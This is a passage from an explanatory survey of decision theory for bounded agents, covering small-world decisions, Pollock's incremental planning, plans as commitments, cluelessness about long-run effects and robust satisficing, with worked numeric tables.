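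The small table and the full one agree if the utility in each cell is the probability-weighted average value of everything that could follow from that act in that state. It is easy to use the wrong average. Suppose a woman can choose between two job contracts, one that pays a bonus if the economy booms and one that pays the same bonus if it slumps. She thinks a boom has a 60% chance. The bonus would be worth 5 to her in a boom, when she would have plenty of money anyway, and 15 in a slump, when it might save her house. Averaged over boom and slump, its value is 9.

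| | Pays in a boom | Pays in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Small table, every bonus worth 9 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| Full table | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |

With the small table she chooses the first contract and loses 3, although 9 is the correct average for a bonus. The same simplification can mislead an observer who uses Savage's method, which is to infer people's probabilities from which event they would rather have a prize depend on. If she correctly chooses the second contract, an observer who doesn't know about the house will conclude that she expects a slump.

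In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) finds a solution in the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory gives a utility to any description of how things might turn out. The utility of a description such as "she gets a bonus and the economy slumps" is the average over all the more detailed ways it could come true. On this theory, the contracts are worth 3 and 6 however finely she divides up the future. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce has also complained that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people face.

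Jeffrey's theory specifies the right number for each cell, but finding that number may be as hard as solving the original problem. To know that a bonus in a slump is worth 15, the woman has to average the values of all the lives she might lead afterwards.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, looked for conditions under which an agent can safely ignore what it hasn't thought of. Let u₁ be the utility of the part of life it is considering and u₂ the utility of the rest. They proved that the best choice in the small table is part of the best choice in the full one if total utility has the form:

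u = u₁ + u₂ + k · u₁ · u₂

and if the uncertainties in the two parts are independent. (The constant k must also be small enough that a better result in one part never makes a better result in the other undesirable.) If k is zero, the two parts simply add up, and independence isn't needed.

One of their illustrations is a woman deciding whether to insure her house in Houston against floods. Suppose she leaves her job out of the decision. The conditions fail if the same hurricane could destroy her house and close her employer, and losing both would be worse than the two losses added together. The small table will then make insurance look less valuable than it is.

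Some theories have trouble even when the agent averages correctly, because a gamble's value can depend on how its outcomes are grouped. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) examines Lara Buchak's theory, which lets cautious people give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The cautious agent in Buchak's main example values a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 at 5/9. If the agent first merges the two worst outcomes into one and rates that one by the same rule, the value falls to 4/9.

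This affects the choice that made such theories attractive. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak's cautious agent shares this preference if the million counts as a certain outcome. But a millionaire's life can still go well or badly. When Thoma and Weisberg added modest uncertainty of this kind, the same agent preferred the gamble, valuing it at 0.900 and the $1 million at 0.887. They discuss a possible defence, that each agent may decide where to stop looking and treat the outcomes there as final, but then two people with the same values and beliefs could rationally make opposite choices because one of them looked further.

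An agent that knows its table is incomplete can try to allow for this. Modica's agent does not treat an act that seems certain to lead to outcome x as equivalent to x itself, because it may have overlooked something. It values the act at:

v₀ + α · (v(x) − v₀)

Here v(x) is the value of x, v₀ is the value of some middling outcome, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the agent's trust in its model. The formula again shrinks estimates, this time to allow for what the agent has failed to imagine. With v₀ at 10 and α at 0.7, an act that seems certain to yield 20 is worth 17, and one that seems certain to yield 0 is worth 3.

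The agent can also add considerations to its decision table as it thinks. Savage held that spelling out more considerations can't change an ideal agent's choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts as "a fact of life" that it can, and concludes that decisions should stay open to revision. One worry is that the agent might accept a bet, think further, and then favour a second bet that, combined with the first, guarantees a loss. The paper replies that nobody already committed to the first bet would take the second.

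None of this is a reason to prefer rules of thumb to expected utility. Greco (2023) makes this point in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, against a theory that people decide by telling themselves stories about the future. The theory's supporters fault expected utility for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small worlds. The woman with two contracts would have made the same mistake if she had followed the rule "take whichever is more likely to pay".

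### Improving one overall plan

The philosopher John Pollock accepted that agents should weigh values by probabilities but denied that they can rank plans that way. In *Against Optimality*, he first argues that they can't choose actions one at a time either. Suppose a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Of the possible single trips, carrying both loads at once has the highest expected value, even though it may damage the springs. Two trips would be better, but someone who compared only single trips would miss this.

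Agents have to choose between plans of different sizes. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office 1, which is worth 10, or to office 2, which is worth 8. Recharging its battery is worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which is better than only delivering to office 1. But delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, and adding another useful errand would be better still. A robot that adopted only plans with no better rival would never adopt any. Forbidding plans that combine unrelated errands doesn't help, because it would also rule out the two trips with the truck.

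The robot could instead compare complete plans, which cover everything it will ever do in every situation, but there are far too many situations to plan for. Pollock uses a puzzle about 300 numbered blocks to show how unnecessary such a plan can be. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes those only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to push a button and can pay $1 between pushes to see which blocks are left.

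Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once without looking. The first push works on a block 55% of the time. A block that stays on after one push must be greasy, so a second push works only 10% of the time. None of the planning programs Pollock surveyed could solve this problem. A complete plan would have to cover more than 10^744 states of knowledge, nearly all of which the simple plan never reaches.

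Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, starts from the master plan, which combines every plan the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent judges a possible change C to the master plan M by its marginal expected value:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M with change C) − EV(M)

When Pollock's agent finds a change that it expects to improve its plans, it makes the change and keeps looking for others. A change can remove plans as well as add them. For example, a robot truck that finds cheaper fuel at another station has to drop its plan to stop at the first one. Simon's satisficer would keep the first station if it was good enough, but Pollock's agent switches.

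An obvious reply is that this only approximates maximising expected value, and that is largely true. Pollock himself ranks master plans by expected value. The paradox of the office robot disappears if the robot keeps everything else fixed and compares 10 with 8, or 15 with 13, and a defender of expected value can say that this was always the right comparison. An agent with a finite life and finitely many options also has a best complete plan. The main point left in Pollock's argument is that no real agent could find that plan, or know that it had found it.

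The two views still disagree about what counts as a failure. If rationality requires the best plan, every real agent falls short all the time. In Pollock's theory, an agent that has made every improvement it has found so far is acting rationally, even if it will find a better plan tomorrow.

The method works well only if plans rarely interfere with each other and the agent can spot most of the cases where they do. Pollock acknowledges this, and assumes that the agent can usually repair the conflict without starting again. Suppose a master plan is worth 20. Buying land alone would lower this to 15, and getting a building permit alone would lower it to 18, but doing both would raise it to 40. Pollock's rule allows the agent to make both changes together, but the agent has to think of the combination first. Hassoon and Dredze's microscope example is the same problem with more stages. The agent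 can also make a small, irreversible improvement, such as selling a house, just before it thinks of a larger one that needed the house.

### Plans as commitments

Looking for improvements takes time, and the world changes while the agent looks. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that a limited agent should therefore treat its plans as commitments, which settle some questions so that it can think about others.

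Someone who has decided to read a certain book today doesn't keep comparing that choice with everything else they could do. They only have to work out whether to buy or borrow the book. They can ignore options that would prevent them from getting it and plan their evening on the assumption that they will have it. They can also leave the details open, because a detailed plan for the distant future will probably be wasted.

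In their design, a quick check called the compatibility filter rejects any new option that conflicts with the agent's plans. A second mechanism, the filter override, picks out conflicting options that deserve a closer look anyway, such as those that promise a large saving. The agent weighs an option only if it passes the filter or triggers the override.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie arrives with a new picture tube to fix a broken display:

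| What Rosie finds | Whether it reconsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the contrast down | Yes, and turns it up | Saves a tube |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better | Yes, and repairs it | Gains less than the time it spent deciding |
| The old tube can be repaired but is nearly worn out | Yes, and replaces it as planned | Wastes time |
| There is a spare tube, which is worse | No | Saves time |
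| There is a spare tube, which is slightly better and easy to compare | No | Misses a gain |
| There is a spare tube, which is slightly better but slow to compare | No | Saves more than it misses |

In the last case, Rosie does something worse than an alternative it knows about, and would have changed its mind if it had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues say that this is no criticism of a well-designed agent. They also show why no design can avoid every bad case. If a robot could deliberate exactly when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it wouldn't need to deliberate, because it could switch to the alternative whenever it was about to deliberate.

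Filtering out conflicting options also looks like maximizing expected value once the time spent thinking is counted. Suppose 100 conflicting options come up each month. Considering one takes effort worth 1, and ten of them would be improvements worth 5 each. An agent that considers them all ends up 50 worse off than one that ignores them all. An agent whose override selects ten options to consider, six of which are improvements, ends up 20 better off than one that ignores them all. The filter is therefore justified under bounded optimality, a standard that applies to the whole program rather than to each choice.

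So expected value can justify having commitments, even though the agent doesn't calculate the expected value of most options it rejects. But it doesn't justify keeping a commitment after the agent has learned, without any extra effort, that another option would be better even allowing for the disruption to its other plans. Agents can also be too committed. Luštrek and Bulitko's pathfinding agent took much longer routes when it carried out every step of a plan before looking again.

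### Cluelessness about the distant future

Pollock's agent and Rosie's designer can at least roughly estimate what their choices will lead to. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can hardly ever do this for the very long run. Delaying a driver by a few seconds may change when the driver's next child is conceived, and therefore which child is born. That child's descendants may affect the world for thousands of years. If so, the effects people can foresee are a tiny part of all the effects of their actions. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

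Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. If there is no more reason to expect good distant effects from one act than from another, the distant effects cancel out in the expected values. Suppose one act is better than another by 1 in its foreseeable effects, and the difference in their unforeseeable effects follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. That act has only a 50.04% chance of turning out better, but its expected value is higher by 1.

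Greaves thought other cases are harder. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this helps later generations and that it harms them. Suppose the lives saved are worth 10, and reasonable estimates of the later effects range from −60 to 80. The total then ranges from −50 to 90. Without a reason to favour one estimate, an agent can't say which choice has the higher expected value.

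Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, identify two problems that this creates for everyday decisions. One is paralysis, because an agent that can't tell which option is best seems to have no basis for choosing. The other is that decisions become too demanding, because if even a trivial choice may have enormous effects, people seem to be required to investigate those effects before doing anything.

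Thorstad and Mogensen use Simon's distinction between substantive rationality (suiting one's goals) and procedural rationality (deliberating well). A donor might compare charities by how many children's lives they save per dollar and ignore all later effects. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that it is often rational to use simple procedures like this, even when they leave out the effects that matter most. The donor can then choose rationally without years of research and without knowing which donation is best. Karlan (2020) defends rules of thumb in a similar way, arguing that ideally rational advisers would tell people to use them instead of more complicated ideal rules.

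Critics object that the evidence that such procedures work comes only from their results over years or decades. The donor's rule may reliably save children, but this is weak evidence about its effects in a thousand years. Simple rules often predict better because they are less prone to overfitting, but this doesn't answer the objection. Jiang's planners did better with short horizons when the researchers scored them in a world like the one their data came from. If the distant future works in ways nobody has thought of, a simple rule and a complicated one may both be wrong about it.

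One reply is that no procedure, including careful calculation, has a track record in the distant future. If all procedures are equally unproven, the agent may as well use one that takes little effort. The value of computation supports this for ordinary choices, however high the stakes, since spending an hour working out how a trip to the shops will affect the year 3000 almost certainly won't improve the decision.

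That deals with the demands on ordinary people better than it deals with paralysis. A government deciding on its nuclear policy might well learn something useful from years of research, so it can't use the same excuse. The agent also has to choose a procedure somehow. If a procedure is rational because it tends to lead to good results overall, comparing two procedures means comparing their long-run results, and the agent is as clueless about those as it was about the two donations. If a procedure only needs to have good foreseeable results, the agent can choose one, but it still needs a reason to set aside the results it can't foresee.

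### Planning under deep uncertainty

Organisations sometimes have to make decisions whose effects will last for a century. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* describes the Thames Estuary 2100 project, in which planners had to decide how to reinforce the river wall through central London. A wall too low would leave historic areas open to flooding, and one too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. Researchers call this deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers are very unsure about the probabilities, what each option would lead to, or how to value the results.

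The paper lists three usual defences of rules of thumb: they give good choices for little effort, people often can't carry out anything more complicated, and simple rules sometimes predict better even when effort doesn't matter. The first two defences are weaker for organisations, which can hire analysts and often have more at stake. For example, taking the first acceptable option makes sense when buying an apple, but not when buying an apple orchard.

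Robust satisficing is a more careful rule for such cases. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option that meets it under the widest range of conditions. Ben-Haim's rule for choosing between the near plan and the far plan is one version. Another uses a list of possible futures:

1. List the options and the futures to consider.
2. Work out the result of each option in each future.
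3. Set the minimum acceptable result.
4. Choose the option that reaches it in the most futures.

This takes one calculation for each combination of option and future, and needs no probabilities. The table gives invented values for three river walls, compared with leaving the old wall alone. Some values are negative because people build more homes behind a wall they trust, and lose them if it fails.

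| Sea-level rise | Low wall | Middle wall | High wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 m | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.5 m | −10 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 m | −30 | −10 | 9 |

If the minimum is 5, the low wall reaches it in two futures, the middle wall in three and the high wall in two, so the planners build the middle wall. If they only want to avoid a loss, the high wall avoids one in all four futures.

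Planners who maximise expected value need probabilities, and their choice can depend heavily on them:

| Probabilities, from 0.5 m to 2 m | Low wall | Middle wall | High wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 8%, 2% | 8.6 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | −11.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 |

With the first set of probabilities, the two methods lead to different choices. The low wall is better by about 1.1 on average, but robust satisficing favors the middle wall because it has a 98% chance of reaching the minimum of 5, compared with 90% for the low wall. Choosing the middle wall is sensible if falling below the minimum would be a disaster that the values in the table don't fully reflect. Otherwise, if the first set of probabilities is right, the planners give up average value for no benefit. If the second set is right instead, the middle wall is better by 5.

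Someone who maximises expected value could also allow for not knowing which probabilities are right, by weighting the different sets of probabilities. Equal weights on the first two sets favour the middle wall, the same choice as robust satisficing with a minimum of 5. But equal weights on all three favour the high wall, and the planners have no better basis for these weights than they had for the probabilities.

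Robust satisficing doesn't entirely escape this problem, because the choice depends on which futures the planners list. Suppose they add rises of 2.5 and 3 metres, in which only the high wall reaches the minimum. The high wall now succeeds in four futures and the middle wall in three, so the choice changes even though nobody has learned anything about the sea. Counting futures treats them as equally important, which is close to treating them as equally likely. The minimum is also open to dispute. According to the paper on institutional heuristics, a group whose members want different things may find it hard to agree on what is satisfactory.

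The planners could leave part of the decision for later by building a wall of middle height that engineers can raise, and agreeing now on the sea level at which they will raise it. This is a partial plan with a filter override, much like Rosie's. It works only if the sea reaches that level early enough for the engineers to finish before the wall fails.
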